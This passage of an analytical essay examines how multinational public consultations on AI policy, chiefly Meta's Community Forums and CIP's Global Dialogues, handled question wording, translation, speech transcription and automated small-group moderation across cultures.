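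Culture appeared on these agendas mostly as a product feature. In 2024 and 2025, participants compared AI agents tailored to a culture or region with standardised ones. In 2025, they also considered whether an agent should learn about a user's culture by asking or by inferring it from language and location. These questions are useful to a developer, but they don't cover whether people in a given culture would have chosen these options, or would have settled the matter by rating options at all.

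### Human rights as the test

One of the 12 questions in 2023 dealt directly with local and international viewpoints. It asked whose perspectives a chatbot should draw on when it explains a topic, and participants rated seven proposals.

| Whose perspectives | Condition in the proposal |
|---|---|
| International organisations | even where they conflict with local or national perspectives |
| The user's national organisations | "regardless of their human rights records or treatment of marginalized groups" |
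| The user's national organisations | "unless the perspectives are inconsistent with fundamental human rights or marginalize some groups" |
| The user's local organisations | the same "regardless" condition |
| The user's local organisations | the same "unless" condition |
| The country where the chatbot was created | none |
| Local media and national organisations' guidance | even if they contradict the chatbot maker's values |

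In full, most of these proposals begin by saying that chatbots "should provide the tradeoffs" on a topic. The writers had therefore already decided that a chatbot would present issues as trade-offs, much as the forum did, and left participants to decide whose perspectives it should use.

In the two proposals about national organisations, the human rights wording applies to different things. "Regardless" refers to an organisation's record, and "unless" refers to the content of its views. A health ministry with a terrible record may still have a good vaccination schedule, and a charity with a spotless record may publish something that demeans a minority. A participant who wanted the schedule but not the demeaning article would have had reason to support both proposals, even though one appears to require respect for human rights and the other doesn't.

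The writers also applied the human-rights test only to national and local organisations, not to international bodies or the country where the chatbot was created, which for Meta's products would usually be the United States. A Brazilian participant therefore considered the human-rights record of Brazilian organisations but not of American ones. Not all the wording disadvantaged local sources, though. The proposal about local media opens with an argument in its favour: "To ensure information is culturally relevant".

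After the discussions, majorities in all four countries supported the "unless" version for national organisations, but no country had a majority for the "regardless" version. Chang and colleagues infer that participants cared most about whether the organisations respected human rights and marginalised groups. The results show that participants preferred this condition to openly ignoring human rights, but not that it mattered most to them, because none of the proposals made accuracy, independence from the government or religious standing the condition instead.

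There are still good reasons to write human rights into the options. If every country rates the same two sentences, researchers can roughly compare the answers, although a German and an American would picture quite different national organisations. Offering both versions also lets people who think outsiders shouldn't judge their institutions say so, by supporting "regardless". The human rights test also protects the minority under discussion, which will often have no member in a room of about ten strangers.

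Meta had its own reasons to want such a test. The *2025 Meta Human Rights Report* (Meta, 2026) refers to the company's commitments under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and to its corporate human-rights policy. Given these commitments, Meta could hardly have built a chatbot that disregards human rights, even if a forum had asked for one. They may have influenced the wording, but that is a guess.

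The survey presented human rights as the limit on local perspectives before participants had discussed either. They might reasonably have asked who decides that a view violates a right, or what happens when two rights conflict, as free expression and protection from religious hatred sometimes do. Some did raise this in their groups. The Behavioral Insights Team found that many groups treated respect for human rights as a baseline but struggled with what counts as "widely accepted", and saw that this made universal standards hard to impose. The rating scale could not record that difficulty, because someone who rejected both versions out of distrust for whoever would apply the test gave the same low score as someone who disliked national organisations.

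A participant who judged sources by something other than human rights, such as honesty or piety, had no way to say so. The organisers could have asked an open question before the ratings about what makes a source unfit to quote, and then written the options from the answers. This criticism does not imply that human rights are a foreign idea in the countries concerned. Diplomats from China, Lebanon and Chile helped draft the Universal Declaration of 1948.

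They did ask participants what messages they wanted to send to technology companies, and privacy and data security ranked highest. But these messages can't change the proposals that people rate. The Living Library, a digest of writing on governance, carries an essay by an observer who had seen Meta's process from the inside. The observer was excited about it as a proof of concept, but argued that participants would need more power and agency for it to be truly democratic, and that it should be more public and transparent. Publishing the names of the committee members and the drafts of the proposals would be an easy way to start.

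### Questions in Global Dialogues

CIP leaves more of the content to participants because some of its questions are open. In each round of Global Dialogues, CIP repeats some questions to track change, asks participants to judge what an AI system or a policymaker should do in given scenarios, and includes questions from partners.

Repeating the same questions lets CIP see whether trust in AI is rising, but it also makes the questions harder to change. If a question turns out to make little sense in rural Pakistan, CIP can either rewrite it and break the series or keep it and continue collecting poor answers. Scenarios are easier for people who don't usually think in terms of principles, because they offer something definite to react to. But somebody has to invent the details, and a story about a man asking his own phone for advice in private fits some households much better than others.

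The biggest difference from Meta's forums is that participants answer in their own words. They can reject the premise, quote scripture or describe what happened to a relative, even if no committee anticipated such an answer. But other participants read the answers quickly and often in translation, so a long story that depends on knowing the relative's village will probably do worse than a general sentence about trust.

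Partners can come from research labs, AI companies, civil society organisations or governments, and CIP helps them design their questions. CIP compares this to a rocket carrying several customers' payloads. Involving partners widens the range of topics, and CIP has suggested whole rounds on AI and faith or on how people in the Global South understand AI safety. But an organisation has to know that CIP exists and have staff who can work with it, which favours well-connected organisations.

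Large companies can also influence the agenda this way. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), reports that CIP developed one round in close partnership with the companies' Industry-Wide Forum. The round examined how far people would trust AI agents, and CIP introduced the subject as a trade-off among convenience, privacy, speed, efficacy and oversight. Participants could write their own answers, but the same circle of organisations supplied the subject and much of its framing for both the round and the forum.

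### Statements written by participants

On Polis, participants write most of the statements that the others vote on. If the topic were a chatbot's sources, one person could submit "Foreign organisations should not decide which of our institutions are respectable", and another "A chatbot should not quote the ministry about my people". The organisers wouldn't need to have thought of either concern, and participants would vote on statements written by people who hold these views, whose wording is often blunter than a consultant's summary.

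The format suits short claims that a stranger can understand without context, but is much less suited to reasons, conditions and replies. *AI Mediation for Deliberation*, a paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues more generally that a process structured around discrete statements and voting may miss deeper engagement with the reasoning behind people's views. The format most disadvantages people who argue by telling a story or by building on what an older speaker has just said. It also makes countries harder to compare, since Germans and Brazilians might write entirely different statements.

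Two of OpenAI's grant teams used participants' words in other ways. According to OpenAI, Democratic Fine-Tuning drew out people's values in a chat dialogue, and Generative Social Choice condensed many free-text opinions into a short list. Both let people start from their own concerns instead of a ready-made proposal, although software or researchers then had to interpret those concerns. In all these formats, the host still chooses the topic and the opening prompt, and participants who think the topic is wrong can do little except say so in a statement.

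### Cases instead of principles

Case Law for AI Policy, another of the OpenAI grants, began from a different idea of how people reason than Meta's 2023 forum, which Broxmeyer described as a discussion of the principles that chatbots could reflect. The grant team of Quan Ze Chen, Kevin Feng, Inyoung Cheong, Amy Zhang and King Xia set out to collect scenarios in which people interact with AI. Experts, members of the public and other stakeholders would take part in a process, modelled on case law, for making judgements about AI.

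Judges who work from case law compare a new dispute with earlier ones and ask whether the differences matter. The human-rights question could work the same way. If a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may evict her, and the only local guidance comes from a ministry with a poor human-rights record, most people would probably let the chatbot quote the guidance. But if the tenant belongs to a minority the ministry has mistreated, and the guidance leaves out a protection she is entitled to, many of the same people would want the chatbot to add a warning or find another source. They would have drawn a fairly precise line without having to rate human rights against national perspectives.

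Cases make it easy to express exceptions, and people can agree on a verdict even if they disagree about why, as a Catholic and an atheist might if both wanted the warning. Cases are less useful for saying what should happen in general, which a company with hundreds of millions of users eventually needs to know. Cases also depend on local detail. The eviction example assumes written guidance and a landlord who pays attention to it, but if organisers rewrote it for each country, they could no longer be sure that everyone had judged the same case.

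The method is not culturally neutral either. Its name comes from the common-law tradition, which is used in the United States, India and Nigeria, while courts in Germany, Spain and Brazil work mainly from written codes. Islamic and Jewish jurists, however, have also long reasoned by analogy from earlier rulings. People everywhere compare new situations with old ones in daily life, so the approach may still work better across cultures than a list of principles.

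The choice of cases would have much of the influence that the wording of proposals had in Meta's forum. If most cases involved office workers asking for legal and medical advice, the process would produce careful rules for office workers. The team designed its own process, but OpenAI had already set the subject for all ten grants by asking how people should decide the rules for AI.

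## Translation and speech transcription

The main difference between two of the human-rights proposals in Meta's 2023 forum was that one set its condition with "regardless of" and the other with "unless". The organisers presumably wrote both in English, so translators had to preserve that difference in Portuguese, German and Spanish without making either proposal sound harsher or milder. If they failed, participants in the four countries rated slightly different proposals.

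Organisers handled language in three ways. Meta's forums grouped people into video rooms by language. Global Dialogues used software to translate between participants in a single text conversation. Rappler's team in the Philippines let people speak local languages and used software to transcribe what they said. Errors have different effects in each case, and whether anyone notices them depends on who can compare the original with the translation or transcript.

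### Rooms that share a language

The 2022 metaverse forum was the largest attempt at separate-language discussion. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced 23 languages, but Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, later gave 19 in an essay for *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a collection by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues. Neither text explains the difference, which could come from counting regional varieties separately.

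In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024) describe how Stanford's platform forms its small groups. Organisers set up batches of rooms with the same agenda, and different batches can use different languages. Participants are randomly assigned to rooms only within a batch.

Participants who shared a language weren't always grouped together either. The 698 North Americans and 149 British participants in the paper's data were in separate batches, although both groups discussed the same agenda in English. Americans might have met Canadians that weekend, but they didn't meet British participants, probably because of time zones.

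After the forum, 75% of participants agreed that they had "learned a lot about people very different from me". Participants were grouped into rooms by language, so most of the people they learned about must have differed from them in age, class, region or opinion rather than language.

The organisers had to translate the briefings, the videos and the questionnaire. Siu writes that every participant watched identical videos and followed the same prompts, so differences in presentation could not explain any change in opinion. This is a good argument within one language, but across 19 languages it also requires equally good translations, because a clumsy translation is itself a difference in presentation.

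Participants can't easily spot a clumsy translation. Someone who reads a strange sentence in their own language can't tell whether the translator made a mistake or the company meant it, and everyone else in the room has the same sentence. The group may well agree on an interpretation and have a lively discussion of something the organisers never proposed.

Neither Meta's list of its forums nor the summary in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) names the languages used in the October 2024 forum on AI agents. Turkey and Saudi Arabia each have an obvious main language, but in India, Nigeria and South Africa the choice of language largely decides who can take part. Hindi is the first language of fewer than half of Indians, fewer than one in ten South Africans speak mainly English at home, and Nigerians speak several hundred languages.

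If the organisers kept to one language per country, as in 2023, they probably used English in Nigeria and South Africa. This would have excluded people who can follow the news in English but can't debate in it for a weekend. These people tend to have had less schooling. People Powered's *Participant support*, a guide for organisers, warns that expecting people to contribute in a language they don't speak gives power to speakers of the dominant one. Meta says it helps participants with technology, internet access and childcare, but doesn't list interpreters. Without the list of languages used, we can only guess who was missing.

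### One conversation in seven languages

Global Dialogues involves two rounds of translation. According to Banks, software first translates the questions into seven languages, and people then adapt the wording to each region. During the session, Remesh's software translates participants' answers so that everyone else can read them and vote, but nobody has time to adapt these translations.

Adapting the questions helps people understand them, but it can also change what is being asked. For example, if an adapter replaces an unfamiliar example with a local one, participants in that region may answer a slightly different question. Researchers could use the adapters' notes to judge how often this happened, but Banks doesn't mention any.

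The live translation carries more risk. In the participant's remark about an AI system, "She understood exactly what I meant", the word "she" may have come from the translation software. Turkish and Indonesian each use a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so if the participant wrote in one of those languages, a researcher could not use the remark as evidence that people think of chatbots as female.

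Hardly anyone in the session could catch such an error. The author knows what she wrote but not how it reads in Portuguese, while a Brazilian voter sees a fluent sentence and has no reason to doubt it. Voters also respond to the translated text, so if the software drops a "perhaps", the tally records support for a more confident claim than the author made. Someone who reads both languages would have to compare the two versions afterwards, and Banks doesn't describe such a review.

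There is also some doubt about what the software translated. Remesh's *Supported Languages*, a help page for customers, says the platform "does not automatically translate participant responses". It suggests that moderators install a Google Translate extension to read answers in other languages, and warns that the result may be inaccurate. This contradicts Banks unless the page covers only ordinary sessions. That is the most likely explanation, because Remesh has a separate feature for conversations in several languages. Without live translation, participants could have voted only on answers they could already read, and Global Dialogues would have been seven separate conversations instead of one.

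Banks doesn't name the seven languages. Remesh lists about 35, including Danish, Finnish, Hindi, Bengali and Tagalog, but the only African language is Arabic. A Hausa speaker in northern Nigeria or an Amharic speaker in Addis Ababa would therefore probably have to take part in English, or not at all. The list also has an entry for "Other", but no explanation of how well it works. Arabic speakers can use their own language, but Remesh doesn't reverse its screen layout for right-to-left reading.

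### Turning speech into text

Rappler's team held more than a dozen consultations with people from across the Philippines between September and November 2023. It used Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software, to transcribe the discussions led by human moderators. OpenAI reported that Whisper's uneven performance across languages made transcription difficult in three major Philippine languages, Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. Rappler adds that some of the errors significantly changed the meaning of what participants said. Neither organization gives an error rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the material the errors affected. The software also dates from 2023, and newer systems may do much better.

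Because of the errors, anyone who worked from the transcripts would have analysed some opinions that no participant held. The discussions themselves weren't affected, since people in the group could hear one another and a moderator who missed something could ask. Rappler's team presumably caught the errors because it included people who spoke the languages. An analyst in San Francisco reading the same transcripts in English translation would probably have noticed nothing odd.

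Stanford's platform relies on transcripts too. Siu explains that staff use them to follow many discussions at once as they happen, and organisers later use them to find out why participants supported or opposed a proposal. The software also alerts staff to toxic language. If it recognises speech poorly in one language, staff will be less able to follow those discussions, and organisers will have weaker evidence of participants' reasons. Siu doesn't report how accurate the transcripts were in each language.

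The platform's developers know that transcripts can be poor. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, list accurate recordings and transcripts among the advantages of meeting online. But when the researchers had a language model rate participants' contributions for the 2024 paper on contribution quality, they told it that the text came from a "noisy speech-to-text system". They also discarded contributions shorter than 100 characters, partly because short ones were often less reliable. The contributions were in English, for which speech recognition usually works best.

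The only metaverse forum participants in that paper were the North American and British ones, who made up about 13% of the forum. The researchers chose their rooms because these had matching demographic information. That is reasonable for a study of method, but it means the paper's evidence about what a good contribution sounds like comes entirely from English speakers.

### Whether a question means the same thing everywhere

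Survey researchers call the condition that all these translations have to meet measurement equivalence. A question must mean the same thing, and people must use its answer scale the same way, in each language and country. A simple model of an answer shows what can go wrong:

answer = *a* + *b* × opinion + random error

Here *b* is how strongly the answer responds to a person's opinion, and *a* is a constant shift up or down, which might come from a warmly worded translation or a local habit of giving high marks. If *b* is the same in two countries, researchers can compare how much opinions changed. To compare the averages, they also need *a* to be the same.

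Suppose Germans and Brazilians hold the same opinion of a proposal, 6 out of 10, but the Portuguese wording adds a point. The Brazilian average will be 7 and the German average 6. If a weekend of discussion then raises both opinions by one point, the averages become 8 and 7. The gap between the countries still comes only from the wording, but the measured change is correct in both.

Stanford's before-and-after comparisons are therefore better protected against translation problems than its comparisons between countries, but the protection is incomplete. Someone who learns over the weekend what a chatbot's "hallucination" is may read the second questionnaire differently from the first. Percentages are also more sensitive to wording than averages. Support for the metaverse forum's video-access proposal rose 12 percentage points, while its average rating rose only 0.44 on the 0–10 scale. Many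 people must have been close to the line between supporting and not supporting the proposal, so a slight difference in wording could move them across it.

Researchers test for equivalence in several ways. In back-translation, a second translator who hasn't seen the original turns the translated question back into the original language, and the researchers compare the two versions. This catches plain mistakes, but a stiff, literal translation can easily pass because it converts back neatly. Cognitive interviews are better at finding questions that people misread. An interviewer asks a few people in each country to answer a question and explain what they took it to mean.

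To test how people use the answer scale, researchers can ask everyone to rate the same short description of a fictional case. If people in one country consistently rate it higher, they may be more generous with the scale. Researchers can also check whether answers to several questions about the same attitude are related to each other in the same way in each language. This second check needs a few hundred respondents per language. The baseline survey for Meta's 2023 forum had about 4,000 per country, which would have been plenty for any attitude questions that everyone answered. A single round of Global Dialogues averages fewer than 150 people per language, so the Collective Intelligence Project would probably have to combine several rounds.

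The organisers' accounts describe very little of this work:

| Exercise | Languages | Who translated | Tests before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaverse forum, 2022 | 19 or 23 | not stated | not stated |
| Generative AI forum, 2023 | Portuguese, German, Spanish, English | not stated | not stated |
| Generative AI forum, 2024 | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Global Dialogues | seven, not named | software, then people who adapted the wording | pilot with 20 people |

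Translations may have been checked even where the table has gaps. Stanford's announcement of the metaverse results refers readers to a separate methodology report, and YouGov and the other survey companies may have translation routines that nobody described. But Chang and colleagues explain the weighting of the 2023 samples in detail, including the order of the adjustments, and don't discuss translation in the same account. Readers can judge from it whether the sample had the right number of older women, but not whether the translated questions kept their meaning.

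The pilot for Global Dialogues tested timing, question flow and the technical set-up with twenty people, an average of fewer than three per language. Banks doesn't suggest that anyone asked them how they understood the questions. He reports that going from question design to preliminary results takes one or two weeks, which leaves hardly any time to check people's understanding through cognitive interviews in seven languages. The Collective Intelligence Project could still run these interviews for the questions it repeats every round, where an error does the most harm.

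One result from 2023 shows why such interviews would be useful. Brazilians were the most positive about AI of the four national groups. Before the discussions, 78% said it had a positive impact, compared with 50% of Americans. Yet only about half of the Brazilians agreed that chatbots were saving companies time and resources by automating tasks, compared with more than 70% in each of the other countries. Perhaps Brazilians saw the benefits elsewhere, since the statement they agreed with most was that chatbots help people become more creative. But the Portuguese wording may also have suggested job losses more strongly than the English did. A dozen interviews in São Paulo would probably have shown which explanation was right.

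German participants rated the statement that chatbots "replicate biases" in their training data. A German translator has to choose between *Verzerrungen* (distortions) and *Vorurteile* (prejudices). After the discussions, agreement rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States but by only 3.9 in Germany. The choice of word might have contributed to that difference, or Germans might have been less persuaded. Publishing the questionnaires in all four languages would take little effort and would let German speakers see which word was used.

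### Explaining a view to someone from another culture

Even perfect translations would not have made participants in Meta's forums explain themselves to people from another culture. Participants in a video room do have to justify what they say, because others can object or ask for reasons, but those others already share much of their background. An Indian participant who thinks an AI agent should consult the household before buying something can rely on the others to know roughly what a household is and who speaks for it. She never has to explain this to an American who lives alone and thinks the decision is his, or hear his reasons.

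Participants in Global Dialogues encounter people from other cultures only as short pieces of translated text. An American participant can vote against an Indian participant's answer without asking what she meant, and she has no chance to explain it to him.

Translation software makes reasons that depend on local knowledge even harder to convey, because a plain general claim usually survives translation better than a proverb or a joke. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, makes a similar argument about Polis, which limits statements to 140 characters and allows no replies. She traces this style of discussion to an Enlightenment ideal in which people set aside their private, emotional selves and say things that make sense outside their original context. By comparison, the contributions that researchers kept from the North American metaverse rooms averaged 387 characters, and others in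 the room could reply.

The European Union has shown that people can discuss policy aloud across languages if the organisers provide interpreters. DemNext's *Join the Conversation* describes citizens' panels where participants listened through headphones to live human interpretation in any of 24 languages. A listener puzzled by an interpreted sentence can say so, and the speaker then knows to rephrase it, whereas in a translated text session neither of them would discover the misunderstanding.

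Interpreters are expensive, and Meta could not have provided them for everyone. Siu estimates that without software to run the rooms, the metaverse forum would have needed over 500 human moderators fluent in 19 languages, and mixed-language rooms would have needed interpreters as well. But the 2023 forum used only four languages, so Meta could feasibly have invited a few dozen of its 1,545 participants to an extra session with interpreters, where Brazilians and Germans could have asked one another about the proposals on which their countries disagreed.

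## How discussion was moderated

Meta ran the small groups on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, so it did not have to hire hundreds of moderators. The software used fixed rules in place of a moderator's judgement. It applied the same rule to quiet participants in every language, whereas a human moderator could guess why an older woman had said nothing for an hour and decide whether to call on her.

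The designers automated moderation mainly so that deliberation could scale. Siu told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the dream was to have hundreds of thousands of groups deliberating at once. The designers also wanted to fix some faults of ordinary meetings. *Self-Moderating Online Focus Groups and Deliberation*, a page from the Brown Institute, a media-innovation institute that supported the work, lists small groups that dominate the conversation, single topics that take up too much time, and biased moderators.

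The software treats a long discussion of one topic as a fault, which reflects its designers' view of what a meeting is for. People with a different view of meetings may not consider it a fault.

### A session on the platform

Sharing4Good's *Online Deliberation Platform* describes an early version of the software that gave brief instructions, prompted people to introduce themselves and then displayed the arguments for and against each topic in turn. Each speaker had up to 45 seconds, and others who wanted to speak joined a queue.

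Chang and colleagues report that in Meta's 2023 forum, the platform controlled the speaking queue, nudged people who hadn't volunteered to talk, intervened if someone was uncivil, and moved the group through the proposals. It also helped the group write its questions for the plenary session with the experts.

If the software detects toxic behaviour, or one participant reports another, the automated moderator asks the group whether the report is justified and acts on the answer, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology.

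Participants had some control over the discussion, but the organisers chose the topics and the rules. Participants could ask for a turn, judge a report about somebody else and help to write a question. In Taiwan they could also correct the live transcript and vote on which ideas to bring up, according to a speaker whose remarks are on SayIt, a transcript archive. In *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It’s Turning to AI*, Ovadya (2023) put "democratic" in quotation marks when describing the metaverse forum. This seems fair if a democratic discussion is one whose participants can change how it works.

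### Equal turns

The queue applies a norm of equal turns. A retired judge and a student wait in the same line, get the same amount of time, and cannot interrupt each other. The builders intended this. In the Brown Institute's *2020-21 Magic Grant Profile*, one of them describes the challenge as getting groups to moderate themselves while encouraging equitable behaviour.

Other traditions have their own ideas about fair turn-taking. In *Long Walk to Freedom*, his autobiography, Nelson Mandela describes the tribal meetings he watched as a boy in South Africa. Everyone who wanted to speak did so without interruption, and a meeting could last many hours. The regent listened throughout and spoke only at the end, when he summed up and tried to find consensus. If people still disagreed, they held another meeting.

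Stanford's queue would suit part of this well, since it also lets people finish without interruption, but it has no role like the regent's. A participant could wait until the others had spoken and then sum up, but the software might move the discussion on before her turn, and the others would have no reason to treat her summary as more than one opinion. Mandela also notes that women had no say in these meetings. On Stanford's platform they had the same right to a turn as the men, and many South African women would presumably think that was worth losing the regent for.

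Short turns are harder for people who argue by telling stories. A person speaking at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute can say about 110 words in 45 seconds. That is plenty for an opinion and a reason, such as "I don't want a chatbot to remember my conversations, because my children use the same phone," but leaves little room for the story behind it. Contributions in the North American metaverse rooms averaged 387 characters, or about 70 words, so participants there mostly made brief points, although we can't tell whether the time limit was the reason.

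A speaker who runs out of time partway through a story can rejoin the queue, but by then two or three people may have spoken about something else. She also gets the same amount of time whether she speaks for herself or reports what forty members of her congregation decided. Equal time is less obviously fair when some speakers represent a group than when everyone speaks for themselves.

### Silence and nudges

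Nudging quiet participants is based on the assumption that a good contribution is spoken aloud. There is a sensible reason to assume this, since others can't learn from a thought nobody expresses. The Stanford *Online Deliberation Platform* page presents a better opportunity to speak up as one of the design's main purposes.

People keep quiet for different reasons. One participant may agree and have nothing to add. Another may think it rude to contradict a man her father's age, and a third may consider silence the politest way to disagree. Software that responds to how much people have said can't distinguish between these reasons.

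The nudge probably helps the second participant, because nobody can accuse her of pushing herself forward when the software has prompted her to speak. Politeness might make a human moderator hesitate to call on a young woman before an older man, but it doesn't affect the software.

The nudge could make things worse for the third participant. If he answers with a vague "I think the others have covered it", an analyst reading the transcript may take this as agreement, even though everyone in the room understood it as a refusal. The private survey at the end limits the damage because his rating counts as much as the most talkative person's, but he still loses the chance to persuade the others.

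### Civility

Because the group judged each report, the designers did not need to write a single definition of rudeness that applied in every country. Brazilian participants decided what counted as rude in their own groups, as did German participants. This is one of the more culturally flexible parts of the platform, though the designers may not have intended this.

Letting participants vote on complaints works less well for a minority within the room. Suppose a participant from a disadvantaged caste in India objects to a word that the other nine use every day. If the group votes on her complaint, she will probably lose, and she will then expect little support for the remaining three hours. A trained moderator who knew the word's history could step in without a vote.

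Some forms of vigorous discussion may also look like bad behaviour. In many families, people talk over one another to show interest, and a raised voice means only that the subject matters. The speaking queue prevents people from talking over one another. Someone used to arguing this way would find the discussion calm but perhaps rather cold, because everyone waits several minutes to respond to what was said.

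### The timed agenda and the experts

The platform's timed agenda ensures that a group reaches the later proposals. If ten people each took one full 45-second turn on each of the 38 proposals in the 2023 forum, the discussion would last four and three-quarter hours, even without any replies.

The Community Forum schedule assumed that participants could finish thinking about a proposal in the time set aside for it. A participant could talk to her family on Saturday night, but on Sunday the group moved on to other proposals. In Mandela's account, a group that couldn't agree met again, and people had time in between to consult others or cool down.

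Writing questions for the experts encourages a particular attitude to authority. It is less deferential than listening to a lecture, because the groups decide what to ask and the panellists hold competing views, so participants don't simply have to accept what an expert tells them. But it does suggest that specialists are the right people to settle a doubt, and that the fairest way to use them is to hear from both sides. Someone who would rather ask a priest or an aunt about romantic chatbots had nobody on the panel to ask, unless the organisers had invited such a person.

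The groups also had to agree on their questions. This keeps the plenary short and makes it harder for one enthusiast to take over, but it favours questions that most people find interesting. A deaf participant who wanted to know how a voice assistant would work for her would first have to persuade about nine hearing people to use the group's question on it.

### Do deliberative rules favour some speakers?

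Political theorists were arguing about rules for discussion long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), Lynn Sanders argued that inviting everyone to take part on equal terms doesn't make them equal. She cited research on American juries, in which men tended to talk more and jurors tended to choose well-educated white men as forepersons. Calls for moderate, reasonable discussion could make this worse by giving others grounds to dismiss anyone who sounded angry or spoke only from experience. Sanders thought people should sometimes give testimony instead, describing their own perspectives without first having to search for common ground.

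In *Communication and the Other* (1996), Iris Marion Young argued that deliberative theorists had mistaken the habits of parliaments, courts and universities for reason itself. These habits reward people who speak assertively, in general terms and without much emotion, and they put women, working-class people and members of racial minorities at a disadvantage. Young wanted to keep argument but add greeting, rhetoric and storytelling as ways to contribute, partly because a story can help outsiders who share none of the speaker's premises understand why something matters.

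In *Deliberative Cultures* (2014), Jensen Sass and John Dryzek argue that people deliberate in every society, but that the places, symbols and habits of speech that make an exchange count as deliberation vary. This view is more optimistic than Sanders's because it means organisers don't have to introduce deliberation to any society. It also raises a difficulty for multinational forums, since people in Lagos may already have a good way to deliberate that is very different from a speaking queue.

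James Fishkin, who developed Deliberative Polling, and Siu have responded mostly with data. In *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (2017), Siu used evidence from Deliberative Polls around the world to examine whether less privileged participants have less influence. One common test is whether the group's opinions move towards those that advantaged participants held at the start. If men begin with an average rating of 7 and women with 5, and the whole group moves from 6 to nearly 7, the men may have dominated. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn applied such tests to 21 Deliberative Polls and found no routine or strong movement towards the views of socially advantaged participants.

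Fishkin and his colleagues also used the method for two Deliberative Polls in rural Uganda in 2014. Many participants couldn't read, so the organisers used video for the briefing. People attended, discussed the proposals and changed some of their opinions, which shows that participants in a Deliberative Poll don't have to be educated Westerners.

But Sass and Dryzek didn't make that claim, and neither did Young. People can learn to follow unfamiliar rules even if they would have preferred others. The test for domination also can't detect an argument that nobody made because it didn't fit the format. If a group never hears a woman's story because it would have taken four minutes, the omission doesn't pull the average towards anyone in particular.

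Fishkin and Siu have shown fairly convincingly that privileged participants in a well-run Deliberative Poll don't routinely pull everyone else's opinions towards their own. Young and Sanders also asked who has to change how they speak to join in. Comparing opinions before and after a poll can't show this, and Young and Sanders have the better evidence on it.

### What participants thought of it

Participants rated Meta's 2023 forum highly, including its small groups, which averaged above 8 out of 10 in all four countries. Brazilians gave the most positive ratings overall.

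Brazilians were the happiest participants, which would be unlikely if the platform's rules had bothered them a lot. This counts against the strongest version of the cultural criticism. It is weaker evidence that the rules suited Brazilians better than Germans, because Brazil's turnout was low and those who came may have been unusually keen, or may have rated more generously.

The ratings may also leave out the least satisfied people. Chang and colleagues count 1,545 participants, and 1,541 people completed the survey after the event. That gap is surprisingly small for a whole weekend of video calls. The researchers most likely counted as participants only those who stayed more or less to the end. If so, the figures exclude anyone who left on Saturday because they didn't get a chance to speak.

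Nobody who answered the survey had tried the same discussion under different rules. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation Experience* (2019), which did compare levels of moderation, reports that heavier moderation made participants see the procedure as less fair and the resulting policy as less legitimate. The study didn't use Stanford's platform, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason not to assume that more moderation always makes people feel more fairly treated.

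The Behavioral Insights Team (BIT) analysed a sample of the 2023 discussions as well as ratings. It found that participants drew on real-life examples and explored ethical arguments, so the short turns did not keep personal experience out of the discussions. One Brazilian participant said they had never thought much about the subject before and had learned a lot. Towards the end, participants urged technology companies to keep holding such events.

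BIT had already evaluated the 2022 climate assemblies to learn whether people would be open or reserved and whether the process would work across cultures and languages. It reported high engagement and satisfaction. One participant said that group members were "not going to shame each other" for their opinions, and another was surprised by how much common ground they seemed to find.

These findings are encouraging, but BIT helped to design both exercises and had an interest in their success. Its public summaries also treat engagement as a single result for everyone. An average can hide a room in which six people talked happily and two listened, and the quotations could all have come from the six. (BIT itself has called for more experiments on whether deliberative processes are equitable and inclusive.)

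### Who spoke and who moved

Speaking time is the most direct evidence on whether equal turns worked. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) compares a Deliberative Poll held on the platform in Japan with an earlier in-person one, with human moderators, on a very similar topic. The platform performed about as well as the human moderators. There was also preliminary evidence that men and women took part more equally online, and participation looked reasonably even across income and education levels.

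Japan is a useful place to test the queue, since many people there defer to age and rank in conversation. Still, the developers evaluated their own product, and they compared two separate events, so something other than the queue could explain the difference. For example, people who joined from home may have felt more at ease than people in a conference room. Equal participation is also only a measure of how much people took part, since a young woman might use all her turns to agree politely with the oldest man in the group.

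Stanford's report on the 2023 Meta forum has chapters on opinions, knowledge and ratings, but none on who spoke. Changes in opinion offer some indirect clues. In Brazil, men became slightly more favourable to human-like chatbots while women became less favourable, which is the opposite of what we would expect if men had dominated the discussion. In Spain, however, women moved towards the men's position on romantic relationships with chatbots.

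The results by age were just as mixed. Before the discussions, Brazilians aged 18 to 24 were the most willing to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. Their support then fell by about 30 percentage points, to the same level as among people over 54. They might have deferred to their elders or heard a good argument about privacy. In Germany, the youngest participants moved further away from everyone else on human-like chatbots. These age groups contained only about 52 Brazilians and 28 Germans, so neither result is strong evidence for a theory about respect for seniority.

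Stanford could use its own data to compare speaking time by age, sex and country, which would show whether the nudges worked equally well across these groups. It would be even more useful to know how often people spoke after a nudge and what they said.

### AI as a facilitator

Most of the Stanford platform's interventions are fairly mechanical. Deliberation at Scale, one of OpenAI's ten grant projects, worked on small-group conversations over AI-facilitated video calls. An AI facilitator could in principle respond to what people say as well as how much they say.

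A facilitator built on a language model could detect that a story has a point and prompt the speaker to finish it. It could also prompt a person who says "we" to clarify whether she means her family or her country, or flag that two people are using the same word differently. Organisers could give it separate instructions for each country, such as letting the oldest participant close the discussion in one place and the newest member open it in another. This would be much cheaper than training hundreds of people to moderate.

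Every intervention by an AI facilitator depends on a view of what a good contribution is. A 45-second limit applies equally to a proverb and a statistic, but a language model may ask for an explanation of the proverb and let the statistic pass. Participants would find that bias much harder to notice than a time limit. OpenAI's grant winners built prototypes in a few months, so it would be unfair to expect Deliberation at Scale to have solved this problem. Anyone who uses an AI facilitator in several countries should check which contributions it follows up on.

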